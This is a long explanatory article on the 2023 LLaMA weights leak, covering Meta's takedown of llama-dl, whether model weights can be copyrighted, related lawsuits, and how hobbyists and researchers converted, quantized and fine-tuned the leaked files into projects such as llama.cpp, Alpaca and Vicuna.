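Engineers and lawyers then review the claim, and GitHub contacts the repository's owner before disabling anything. If GitHub can't tell whether the claim is valid, it leaves the project online. It also offers owners a referral to free, independent legal advice when it processes such a takedown. By 20 March, llama-dl no longer used Meta's link, so such a claim would have been even harder to make. Meta avoided these obstacles by sending an ordinary infringement notice.

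The letter is dated Monday 20 March, and GitHub added it to its public archive at 8:26 p.m. UTC the next day. GitHub normally gives a user about one business day to edit a repository when only part of it is in dispute. It skips that step if the copyright owner claims that the whole repository infringes, and OpSec gave the repository's address without identifying a specific file. GitHub says it puts a standard remark at the top of an archived notice if it first gave repository owners a chance to make changes. Meta's notice has no such remark, so GitHub probably disabled llama-dl without offering Presser that chance.

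Besides removal, OpSec asked GitHub to confirm in writing that it had cut off access and taken "appropriate actions" against the account holder. GitHub can close the accounts of repeat infringers at its own discretion, but a single notice does not make someone a repeat infringer, and Presser's account stayed open.

After the removal, the one-line command on llama-dl's page would have stopped working for new users because it fetched the script from GitHub. Anyone who had already saved the script could keep using it for as long as the mirror lasted. GitHub had no control over the mirror or the torrent.

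OpSec's notice of 20 March named only llama-dl, so it isn't evidence that Meta was also trying to remove Alpaca, a chatbot-like model that Stanford researchers made from LLaMA that month, or Alpaca-LoRA, an independent project to reproduce Alpaca cheaply. Both projects' code was on GitHub in early 2026, though GitHub could have removed it after a separate notice and later restored it.

### Why one address led to 403 removals

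When GitHub disables a repository, it usually leaves the forks online. Forks belong to other users, who may have changed them substantially or have their own license or fair-use defense. GitHub expects the copyright owner to examine each fork and list the ones that infringe, and does not investigate the forks itself.

Reporting forks individually becomes impractical when a project has hundreds of them, so GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. A network is the original repository and all its forks. GitHub may disable the entire network if the sender states that, judging by a representative number of forks, "all or most of the forks are infringing to the same extent" as the original. OpSec copied this statement word for word from GitHub's policy. GitHub then disabled all 403 repositories in the network, llama-dl and its 402 forks.

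OpSec did not state how many forks it had looked at, and GitHub's policy does not set a minimum. OpSec's claim that "all or most" of the forks infringed was still plausible, because the repository had only two files to change and many users fork a project just to keep a copy. But the words "or most" meant that the claim could be true even if some forks did not infringe. Suppose 380 of the forks were identical to llama-dl and the other 22 belonged to people who had deleted the script and kept some notes of their own. OpSec's statement would have been true, but those 22 people would still have lost their repositories, and each would have had to send a counter-notice to get theirs back.

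GitHub tells senders that their oath covers the sentence about forks. OpSec's letter is less clear, because its phrase "under penalty of perjury" introduces only the statement that OpSec had authority to act for the owner. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could have prosecuted OpSec for a careless estimate about the forks.

This was a large removal by GitHub's standards. According to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 19,276 GitHub Projects Last year*, GitHub processed 1,828 valid notices in 2021 and removed 19,276 projects:

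- average in 2021: 19,276 ÷ 1,828 = about 10.5 projects per notice,
- Meta's notice: 403 ÷ 10.5 = about 38 times that average.

GitHub took down 20,517 projects under the DMCA in 2023, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024). If GitHub counts each fork as a project, Meta's letter accounted for roughly 2% of that total.

Disabling a network still does not remove every copy. GitHub records a fork's link to the original when a user creates it with the fork button. If someone downloaded llama-dl's two files and uploaded them as a new project, that repository would have no recorded link to the network, and Meta would have needed another notice to remove it. The copy on the private server was not on GitHub.

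### The counter-notice and llama-dl's return

A draft counter-notice to GitHub, dated 31 March 2023, appeared online. Its stated ground for restoring llama-dl was that copyright does not protect LLaMA. The spaces for the sender's name, address and telephone number still contain placeholders such as "[Your Name]". GitHub requires senders to complete every field, so it could not have acted on the document in that form. The date on the draft is not evidence that anyone filed a counter-notice that day.

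The affected user seems to have filed a counter-notice with GitHub. In early 2024, Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarized a Business Insider article by Kali Hays about the dispute. According to the summary, the user argued that the material did not qualify for copyright protection, GitHub restored it after a brief removal, and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. This second-hand account gives no dates for these steps and loosely describes the disputed material as some of the model's "specifications", although llama-dl contained a download script. Its main point still matches what later happened to the repository.

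Llama-dl is back on GitHub. In early 2026, SourcePulse, a website that tracks software projects, listed shawwn's repository with 4,143 stars, including one from the previous 30 days. Users cannot star a repository that GitHub has disabled, so the page must have been live. GitHub could have restored it because of a counter-notice or because Meta withdrew its takedown notice. The counter-notice is more likely, because Business Insider reported one and there is no sign that Meta withdrew its notice.

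The return was unusual. TorrentFreak reported that less than 1% of the projects GitHub removed in 2021 came back after a counter-notice or a withdrawal. Many users have no defense, but others may not contest even a mistaken notice because they don't care enough about the project to give a company their address and risk a lawsuit.

The exact date on which GitHub restored llama-dl is unknown. GitHub had disabled the repository by 21 March 2023 and had restored it by the time of the Business Insider article. If Presser sent a completed counter-notice on Friday 31 March, the date of the draft, the tenth business day would have been 14 April and the fourteenth 20 April. The repository would then have been down for about four weeks, which would fit the word "briefly", but the filing date is unconfirmed.

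It is also uncertain whether GitHub restored the forks. A counter-notice has to identify the disabled material and its location, so Presser could contest the removal of llama-dl without contesting the removal of the 402 forks, which belonged to other people. GitHub's published procedure includes no commitment to restore a whole network when one user objects, even if a sentence from the copyright owner was enough to disable it.

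Meta could still have sued Presser after the section 512 deadline passed. The deadline determines whether the host may put the material back, not whether the owner has a valid claim, and OpSec's letter had reserved all of Meta's other rights. But in a lawsuit, Meta would have had to prove that it owned a copyright in LLaMA, which it only had to assert in its notices, and a judge might have disagreed.

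## Whether copyright protects model weights

In its takedown notices, Meta assumed that it owned a copyright in LLaMA. Whether that copyright covers the weights is doubtful, because no court is known to have ruled on whether a developer can own a copyright in model weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) found "no settled precedent" and called such a copyright unlikely. It relied on work by the Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that developers probably own neither their models' weights nor their models' outputs.

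### What a copyright could rest on

US copyright covers original works of authorship recorded in a lasting form. Recording is the easier requirement for weights to meet, because they are files that stay the same each time the model runs. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) makes this point about other people's works inside a model, but it applies equally to a developer's own claim to copyright in the weights.

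Originality also requires at least a little creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a publisher copy the white pages of a telephone directory because listing people alphabetically involved no creativity. It also rejected the idea that hard work earns a copyright. Meta therefore could not have relied on the expense of training LLaMA and would have had to point to creative choices.

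Meta's team chose the sources of text and how much of each to use, set the size and design of the models, and trained the small ones for far longer than was usual. The best precedent for claiming copyright based on such choices is probably *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). The Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light, even though a camera made the image. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make someone the author of the weights.

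Meta could also have compared the weights to software. A compiler turns the source code programmers write into object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs. Copying object code infringes copyright even though people can't read it. Weights are also unreadable numbers that determine what a computer does, and the people who downloaded LLaMA copied all of them. In many of the cases where courts allowed copying of functional software, the defendant had copied only part of it, such as the interface, and written the rest independently.

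A third possibility is to treat the weights as a compilation. Someone who selects and arranges other people's material can own a copyright in the selection without owning the material. LLaMA's training mixture was such a selection, and Meta could have argued that the weights were a form of it.

### Why the numbers may have no author

The main objection to copyright in model weights is that no person wrote them. On 16 March 2023, four days before Meta's notice to GitHub, the US Copyright Office published guidance on AI-generated material that compared a user's prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist". Under that reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare can expect a recognizable result, but isn't its author, because the program determines the rhymes and the words.

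Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning may apply to training. Engineers choose the data and the method, but a partly random process sets the billions of individual values. This also weakens the comparison with photography, because a photographer chooses a picture by how it looks, whereas engineers judge a model by how well it performs. If Meta had retrained LLaMA from a different random starting point, the weights would have been different, but Meta probably wouldn't have minded as long as the test scores were similar.

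The Copyright Office kept its position on prompts in a January 2025 report, but that report covered what models produce, not their weights. The courts have also required a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with an AI system listed as its author, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. According to the legal blogger Garrett Ham, the full court refused to rehear the case that May, and the Supreme Court declined to take it on 2 March 2026.

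That case left open whether developers can claim authorship. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the system, but the appeals court did not consider this argument because he had given it up earlier. A company defending a copyright in weights would make a similar argument about its engineers. At least one of them would have to qualify as a human author, because a company gets the copyright in its employees' work only if the employees created something that copyright covers.

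The comparison with software has the same problem. Henderson and Lemley point out that object code is a translation of source code that programmers wrote, while weights have no such original. They consider the code that runs the model, which is the part of an AI system most like ordinary software, the most likely to be protected by copyright. But that code is fairly simple and easy to replace. For example, the decapoda-research conversion of LLaMA ran in Hugging Face's software instead of Meta's.

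They are also skeptical of the compilation argument, since developers collect most of their data automatically and often start from datasets that others have already filtered. LLaMA fits this description fairly well, as most of its training text came from CommonCrawl and C4, a filtered version of CommonCrawl. Meta's choice of proportions might still be original enough, but the copyright would then cover the selection. Someone who copies the weights does not get a list of the selected texts, and the selection is hard to see in the numbers.

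Meta also had a practical reason not to argue that the weights contained the training data, since authors were about to sue it on that theory.

A lawsuit would have tested this, but Meta's takedown notices did not. The owner of a US work generally needs a decision from the Copyright Office on registration before suing, so Meta would have had to tell the Office who the author was. If the Office had refused registration, Meta could still have sued, but it would have started with an official opinion against it.

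### The draft counter-notice's four arguments

The draft counter-notice of 31 March 2023 gave four arguments, of very uneven quality, that LLaMA had no copyright. The draft follows a copy of Meta's notice and a request to write a reply "on the basis that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable". The request looks like a prompt, and a chatbot probably wrote the draft.

The draft's first argument was that nobody could own the model because most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain. This confuses public domain text, in which no one holds a copyright, with publicly available text, which anyone can get. A newspaper article on a free website is publicly available, but the newspaper can still sue people who copy it.

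Meta listed Books3 among its publicly available sources, but the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint* (2023), filed later for three writers, alleged that the dataset held 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated books.

The argument would fail even if all the data had been in the public domain. A new translation of the *Iliad*, for example, has its own copyright even though the original has none. The argument does show, however, that Meta could not base a claim to the weights on the training text alone, because it owned hardly any of that text.

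Copyright protects the way someone expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. The draft claimed that neural networks learn mainly facts, ideas and concepts. This is partly true, but models also memorize wording. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) recovered passages of books from downloadable models. How much a model had memorized depended on its size and family, the book, and the part of the book.

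Model weights can contain copyrighted wording memorized from books. This doesn't support Meta's claim to copyright in the weights, because that wording belongs to the people who wrote the books.

Under the merger doctrine, if there are only one or very few ways to express an idea, copyright protects neither the idea nor its expression. Otherwise the first person to write down a simple rule could stop everyone else from using it. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a commentary on the legal blog of the publisher Wolters Kluwer, finds the merger argument against protecting weights convincing under the European version of the doctrine, because each weight is a simple instruction that can only be expressed as a number.

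There is a mathematical reply. A simple layer in a neural network takes an input *x* and adds up the contributions of its *n* units:

y = b₁f(a₁x) + b₂f(a₂x) + … + bₙf(aₙx)

Here the *a*s and *b*s are weights and *f* is a fixed function. Reordering the units moves the weights around in the file but doesn't change the sum, apart from tiny rounding differences. A layer with only 10 units has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and LLaMA's layers have thousands of units. Many different files can therefore do the same job, so it is hard to claim that Meta's was the only possible expression.

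This reply answers the merger argument by showing that alternatives exist, but it doesn't show that the weights have an author, because nobody at Meta chose one order over another.

The draft's best argument against protection is that weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", however someone writes it down. Weights are steps in a calculation, and people copy them to run the calculation, not to read them. But copyright protects software, which is also functional, so the argument needs a further reason to treat weights differently. The most convincing one is that people write software but not weights.

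The draft never clearly said so. It came closest when it contrasted the weights with "creative expression", but it did not mention human authorship or the Copyright Office's guidance, which was then two weeks old.

### How Meta's notice came back in Kadrey v. Meta

On 7 July 2023, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta for training LLaMA on their books. In paragraph 33 of their complaint, they describe the leak and say that Meta had not disclosed what role it had in it, "if any". In paragraph 34, they cite Meta's takedown notice against llama-dl as an assertion of copyright over the models.

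The lawyers then used that assertion against Meta. They argued that LLaMA was an infringing derivative work because it could not function without the expression it had extracted from the books. (A derivative work is a new version of an existing one, such as a translation or a film of a novel.) US law gives no copyright in any part of a work that uses other people's material unlawfully, so if the lawyers were right, Meta could not own the copyright in LLaMA. In paragraph 51, they accused Meta of "falsely claiming that it has sole copyright" in the models. They relied on section 1202(a)(1) of the DMCA, which forbids knowingly giving false copyright information in order to assist or conceal infringement.

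The word "sole" came from the lawyers; OpSec had called Meta "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in its letter. The writers' complaint and the draft counter-notice both denied Meta's copyright, but the writers argued that LLaMA contained their creative expression, which contradicted the claim in the draft that it contained none.

On 18 September 2023, Meta asked the court to dismiss every claim except the one that it had copied the books for training. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI*, Meta responded to the claim about false copyright information by arguing that section 1202(a)(1) applies only when the false information comes with an exact copy of someone's work. This defense did not require Meta to prove that it owned a copyright in LLaMA.

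Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the dismissal on 20 November 2023 (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). He called the derivative work theory "nonsensical" because LLaMA could not be understood as a recasting or adaptation of any of the writers' books. He rejected the false copyright claim in one sentence, because the writers had not plausibly alleged that LLaMA was an infringing derivative work. The ruling removed their reason for calling Meta's copyright false, but it did not establish that the copyright was real, and Chhabria did not address who, if anyone, had authored the weights.

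The claim about copying the books went ahead, and Meta won most of it on 25 June 2025. By then the case covered 666 books by 13 authors, according to PPC Land's *Court rules Meta used copyrighted books legally for AI training*. Chhabria ruled that training on the books was fair use because it was highly transformative and the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market and reduce sales of their books. With better evidence, that question might have gone to a jury. The ruling applies only to these authors, and others can still sue.

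Two days later, Chhabria dismissed a DMCA claim that Meta had stripped copyright information from the books. The lawyer Barry Sookman quotes the court's reasoning that because fair use isn't infringement, removing the information could not have assisted infringement. The separate claim about Meta's notice had failed in 2023.

The 2025 rulings help Meta's claim to LLaMA in one respect. If training on those books was lawful, their authors cannot argue that unlawful copying voids Meta's copyright. But lawful training does not by itself make the weights copyrightable, and the courts did not decide whether they are, because neither side needed an answer.

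The case is still running, but its recent disputes don't require the court to decide whether Meta owns the weights. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported in June 2026 that the authors had asked for permission to appeal the fair use ruling. In the remaining claims, which don't concern the LLaMA torrent, the authors accuse Meta of sharing pirated books with other users while downloading them by torrent. Meta has argued that any uploading was an integral part of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. On 19 October 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had decided to download two pirate libraries or to use torrents to do so, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

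European courts have addressed the question more directly, but their cases too concern the rights of people whose work was used in training. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes how two of them disagreed. The High Court in London decided that Stability AI's image generator was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs. A Munich court took the opposite view of OpenAI's weights in a case about song lyrics. In July 2026 the Munich court again treated weights as a possible infringement, in a first-instance ruling on the music generator Suno.

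*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the US Copyright Act doesn't specify whether a model's weights are a copy of its training data. In a pre-publication report in May 2025, the Copyright Office said the answer depends on how much protected expression the model has memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* points out that if a court found a model to be an unlawful copy of a book, it could forbid anyone to distribute the model and might order existing copies destroyed. The book's author might then have a better legal claim against people sharing the weights than the company that trained the model would.

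### What Meta's license could do

Without a copyright, Meta could still have relied on the *LLaMA License Agreement* as a contract. However, Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." The agreement could have helped Meta against an approved researcher who leaked the weights, but people who downloaded them from 4chan had not agreed to it.

In January 2024, Meta lost a related claim against Bright Data, a company that collects information from websites, which it had sued for breaking the terms of use of Facebook and Instagram. The court rejected the claim because Bright Data could collect public pages without logging in, and so without being subject to the terms. People could likewise download LLaMA from a torrent without accepting Meta's license, though Meta had a stronger claim against those who had also applied for access and accepted the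 license.

Even against people who had accepted, part of the license might have been unenforceable. Federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state law claims that would create an equivalent right, and US courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. Three cases show the range:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a license that banned commercial use of a database of telephone listings. It reasoned that a contract affects only the two parties, so it isn't equivalent to a copyright.
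- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York threw out a claim that Google had broken a website's terms by copying song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, and its contract claim amounted to a claim over copying.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge in Meta's home district rejected an attempt by the owner of Twitter to control the copying of users' public posts. The judge objected that the company was setting up a private copyright system through terms that it imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

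LLaMA's ban on commercial use closely resembles the term in *ProCD*, and Henderson and Lemley expect courts that follow that case to enforce such bans. They are much less sure that other courts would. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforced in any court, since a rule against military use, for example, is not really about copying.

Without copyright, licenses on weights that a developer gives away would also be weaker. An open license permits copying on certain conditions, and someone who breaks them infringes the copyright. If copying requires no permission, the license binds only people who accepted it as a contract. Mistral, for example, trained its leaked "miqu" model from Llama 2 and so depended on Meta's Llama 2 license. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use.

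### Computer access, database rights and trade secrets

Some people downloaded LLaMA from Meta's own server using the leaker's private link. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, covers people who access a computer, or part of one, that is closed to them. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, so merely breaking a website's rules no longer counts, but using another person's credentials still might. Meta could perhaps have brought a claim under the law against people who used the link during the hours it worked, but not against people who used the torrent or Presser's mirror, because they never accessed Meta's computers.

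Unlike US law, EU law gives the maker of a database a separate right, lasting 15 years, to stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. Because this right rewards investment instead of creativity, it suits weights much better than copyright does. According to a January 2024 post on Wolters Kluwer's blog, weights might qualify. The largest obstacle is that the investment must go into collecting or presenting existing material, and training arguably creates new numbers. The right is also open only to people and companies based in the EU, so Meta, a California company, could not claim it, though Mistral, a French company, could try.

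Trade secret law seems to fit a leak best. It protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not require authorship or creativity, and it can apply to a stranger who acquires the secret knowing that someone else obtained it improperly.

Meta's screening and personal licenses were only moderately strict precautions, because it invited many people to apply and the license dealt loosely with sharing and deletion. A court might still have found these precautions reasonable for the first week.

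Trade secret claims are harder to sustain after the information has been published. The leading California case is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), about a program called DeCSS that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Someone posted it online in October 1999, and many people, including Andrew Bunner, copied it to their own websites. The association that licensed the encryption sued them for revealing its trade secret, and a trial judge ordered them to take the program down. A California appeals court reversed that order in 2004 because, by the time the association asked for it, so many people had republished the program that its contents were probably no longer secret, and an order against Bunner could not make them secret again. Even assuming that someone had originally obtained the information improperly, the court did not consider everyone who repeated it liable forever.

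A secret may survive an internet post that few people see or that the owner gets removed quickly, and the court did not hold otherwise. Meta might therefore have been able to argue that the weights were still secret on the evening they were first posted on 4chan, if it had known about the post. By the time it wrote to Hugging Face, the torrent had been spreading for days. The leaker could still have owed Meta damages for disclosing the secret, but someone who downloaded LLaMA from Hugging Face that summer could argue that the weights were no longer secret.

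## How the files became new models

By the end of March 2023, people were using LLaMA in forms that Meta had never released. Programmers had converted the files to work with other software, shrunk them to fit on laptops and trained chatbots from them. Each change produced new files, often at new addresses, and Meta had to find them before it could list them in a takedown notice.

The new files were also harder to recognize automatically. A host can search for exact copies of a file by comparing fingerprints, as torrent programs do, but a converted file has a new fingerprint even if its weights are unchanged. Fine-tuning also changes most of the weights.

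### Conversion and the first laptop runs

Meta's code for running LLaMA relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its graphics chips. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) points out that running the code therefore required an expensive Nvidia card. At the time, a sufficiently powerful one cost at least $1,599.

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, Bulgaria, got around this with llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a computer's ordinary processor. Gerganov published it on 10 March, about a week after the leak. The first instructions for llama.cpp (2023) describe it as "hacked in an evening" and have four steps:

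1. put Meta's original files in a folder,
2. convert them to the format of ggml, Gerganov's own software library,
3. quantize the result to 4 bits per weight,
4. run the program.

Conversion changes how a file stores the weights, without any new training. It was harder for the larger models because Meta had split each one into several files that the converter had to join correctly. Gerganov had not yet worked out how to join them, so only the 7B model ran. Its text usually deteriorated after 30 or 40 tokens.

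The programmer Simon Willison ran the 7B model that night and the 13B model the next morning, according to his *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023). He used a MacBook Pro laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, far more than either model needed. On 12 March, Artem Andreenko reported running the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and on 13 March Anish Thite got it working on a Pixel 6 phone.

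The phone and the Raspberry Pi were too slow for practical use. Gerganov's example run took about 0.055 seconds per token, compared with 10 seconds on the Raspberry Pi and 26 on the phone. At those speeds, 100 tokens (a short paragraph) take

- 5.5 seconds on Gerganov's Mac,
- 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi,
- 43 minutes on the phone.

### How quantization made the files smaller

The size of a model file is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by 8 to give bytes.

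| Version | Calculation | Size | Hardware needed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B at 16 bits | 6.74 billion × 16 ÷ 8 | 13.5 GB | One large graphics card |
| 7B at 4 bits | 6.74 billion × 4 ÷ 8 | 3.4 GB | An ordinary laptop with 8 GB of memory |
| 65B at 16 bits | 65.2 billion × 16 ÷ 8 | 130 GB | At least two 80 GB data center cards, or eight cards with Meta's default settings |
| 65B at 4 bits | 65.2 billion × 4 ÷ 8 | 33 GB | A computer with 64 GB of memory |

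Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because of the way quantization works. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, too few to store each weight directly. Llama.cpp therefore divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores a scale for each group. If the largest weight in a group is 0.35, the program can use a scale of 0.35 ÷ 7 = 0.05 and round every weight to a whole number of steps:

| Original weight | Number stored | Weight the program uses |
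|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.10 |
| −0.28 | −6 | −0.30 |

In the first version, each scale took 32 bits, which added one bit per weight for a total of 5. At that size, the 7B file comes to 4.2 GB, which matches the file in Gerganov's example. The rounding loses information, so nobody can recover Meta's exact weights from a quantized file.

Gerganov said on 10 March that he did not know how much the rounding harmed the text the model produced. By June, llama.cpp's developers had measured this on a set of Wikipedia articles using perplexity, a score where lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in six would have a perplexity of 6.

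| Model | Bits per weight, including scales | File size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 13.0 GB | 5.91 |
| 7B | 4.5 | 3.5 GB | 6.16 |
| 13B | 16 | 25.0 GB | 5.25 |
| 13B | 4.5 | 6.8 GB | 5.39 |

Quantization raised the 7B model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 4%. The 13B model at 4 bits still had lower perplexity than the 7B model at 16 bits, in a file about half the size. Perplexity is a weak guide to whether a model follows instructions, but these results suggest that someone whose computer had limited memory was better off with a larger quantized model than a smaller unquantized one.

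Quantized models also ran faster because their smaller weights took less time to move from memory to the processor. Lee and colleagues explain that a computer has to move billions of weights for every token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. On a MacBook, the 7B model's time per token fell from 127 to 55 milliseconds.

### Alpaca: a chatbot for under $600

On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a Stanford group described a cheap way to make LLaMA better at following instructions, which conversion and quantization had not done. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 7B model on 52,000 instructions paired with suitable answers.

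People had written only 175 of the original examples. The group gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and used it to generate more for less than $500. Fine-tuning then took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. That is 24 GPU-hours, about 1/3,400 of the 82,432 that Meta had used to train the 7B model.

Five of the students who built Alpaca compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. The tasks were mostly ones such as writing emails and using social media. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Because the test was small and the judges were the developers, the result is better evidence that the models performed similarly on these tasks than that they were equally good overall. Alpaca also made up facts, for example naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and wrote fluent misinformation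 on request.

The group put a demonstration online with a content filter and a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that helps others detect its source. It later took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies, and said the demonstration had mostly served its purpose. The group withheld the weights while it asked Meta for guidance on releasing them.

But the group had already published the examples and the code, so anyone who had LLaMA-7B could skip the $500 step and repeat the training for under $100, without the filter or the watermark. Taori and colleagues recognized that people could get around both safeguards by training their own models, but judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risks.

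Alpaca was for academic use only because LLaMA's license was noncommercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, and the group had not designed adequate safety measures.

### Vicuna and its 90% claim

Vicuna followed on 30 March, from a team at several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi. The Vicuna Team (2023) collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, rather than generating examples. Such conversations often run to several turns, so the team trained the model to take earlier messages into account and raised the maximum text length in training from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048.

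Training the 13B version took a day on eight A100 chips. The team kept the cost to about $300 by renting spare cloud computers at a discount and moving the work whenever the provider took one back. The 7B version cost about $140.

The team advertised Vicuna as having more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. It got this figure by writing 80 questions with the help of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asking GPT-4 to score pairs of answers out of 10.

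| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Google Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

GPT-4 gave Vicuna a total score of 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. Raw LLaMA, which had no chat training, got 74% of Vicuna's total by the same method, so 92% could still be a large gap. Vicuna's total also varied from 638 to 704 depending on the opponent, which suggests that GPT-4 was grading each answer partly by comparison with the one beside it. GPT-4 may also have given higher scores to answers in the style of ChatGPT, whose output was used to train Vicuna.

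The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code. The result is decent evidence that fine-tuning made LLaMA a much better chatbot, but weak evidence of how close Vicuna came to ChatGPT.

### Delta weights: publishing only the difference

The Vicuna team wanted to share its model without handing out Meta's. According to its notes for FastChat, the software it published for running Vicuna, it released the first weights as delta weights "to comply with the LLaMA model license". Delta weights are the new model's weights minus the original's. With three invented weights:

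| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.53 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Delta (Vicuna − LLaMA) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Someone with LLaMA can add the delta to it, number by number, to get Vicuna (for example, 0.50 + 0.03 = 0.53). The delta alone is not enough, because 0.03 could be the difference between many pairs of numbers. The team published its models under the name LMSYS, and its *Vicuna Model Card* for the 13B delta warned that users could not run the delta directly. Combining the two 13B files normally took around 60 GB of memory, though a slower option needed less than 16 GB.

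The makers of two other LLaMA derivatives, Pygmalion and Metharme, used a variant called XOR, which compares two files bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. If four bits of LLaMA are 1011 and the same four bits of the new model are 1110, the published file contains 0101. Comparing the published file with LLaMA in the same way restores the new model's bits exactly.

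It is unclear whether Meta's license required developers to release only deltas, since it permitted some sharing of derivatives. A delta is also computed from Meta's weights, so a strict reading of the license might have restricted deltas too. Still, releasing deltas showed respect for Meta's access rules, because in principle only people Meta had approved could use the resulting model.

Using the delta required the original LLaMA weights, and Meta did not answer everyone who asked for them. In *Prepare Vicuna Weights*, on the page of another model that required Vicuna, cleblainclb complained of getting no reply to a request for LLaMA and asked for an alternative that was "really open". Anyone in that position could find the leaked files instead, and the delta worked equally well with them.

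Someone with both the LLaMA weights and the delta could also combine them and share the result, so that others didn't have to. A Hugging Face user uploaded Vicuna with the delta already added, along with a copy of the Vicuna Team's *Vicuna Model Card* that gave the license as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. In *MiniGPT-4-LLaMA*, the uploader wangrongsheng offered converted weights for a program that could discuss images and told users they needed neither LLaMA-13B nor the Vicuna delta.

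The Vicuna team stopped publishing its weights as a difference from LLaMA's on 22 June 2023, 84 days after the first release, when it published version 1.3 as complete weights. Stanford's group also eventually published Alpaca's weights as a difference from LLaMA's, according to the European Open Source AI Index, which catalogs the openness of AI models.

Another technique, LoRA, produces something similar to a delta but much smaller. It leaves the original weights alone and trains an add-on for some of the model's grids of numbers. Many of the grids in LLaMA-7B measure 4,096 by 4,096. LoRA can represent the change to such a grid as the product of two thin ones:

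- full grid: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers,
- LoRA with a width of 8: 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer.

A LoRA file contains none of Meta's weights, so a copyright notice against it would have been hard to justify even if copyright protected LLaMA.

### What depended on the leak

Much of this work could have happened without the torrent. An approved researcher could convert, quantize or fine-tune the files, and could publish code or delta weights for others. Meta had invited academic researchers to apply for access, and Stanford's team thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA and asked it about sharing Alpaca's weights. The Vicuna team was also largely academic. Alpaca and Vicuna came out after the leak, but that alone doesn't make them products of it, and there is no good evidence that either team used a leaked copy.

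Llama.cpp's dependence on the leak is less clear. The program contains no weights, and in his first instructions, Gerganov told users to obtain the originals but did not say where. By June, the project's developers had banned all links to model downloads and were referring people to Meta. An approved applicant could have written the same program. But without the leak, it would have been useful only to other approved applicants, and it is hard to believe that so many programmers would have tested and improved it so quickly. Willison linked to the pull request with the torrent and imagined "thousands of hackers" starting to experiment.

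The leak therefore probably mattered most because it let more people take part. It let anyone use a delta file, and it gave hobbyists a reason to write software for a model they were not authorized to have. It also meant that Meta could no longer stop a project by ending one researcher's access.

### Counts of derivatives and measures of the effect

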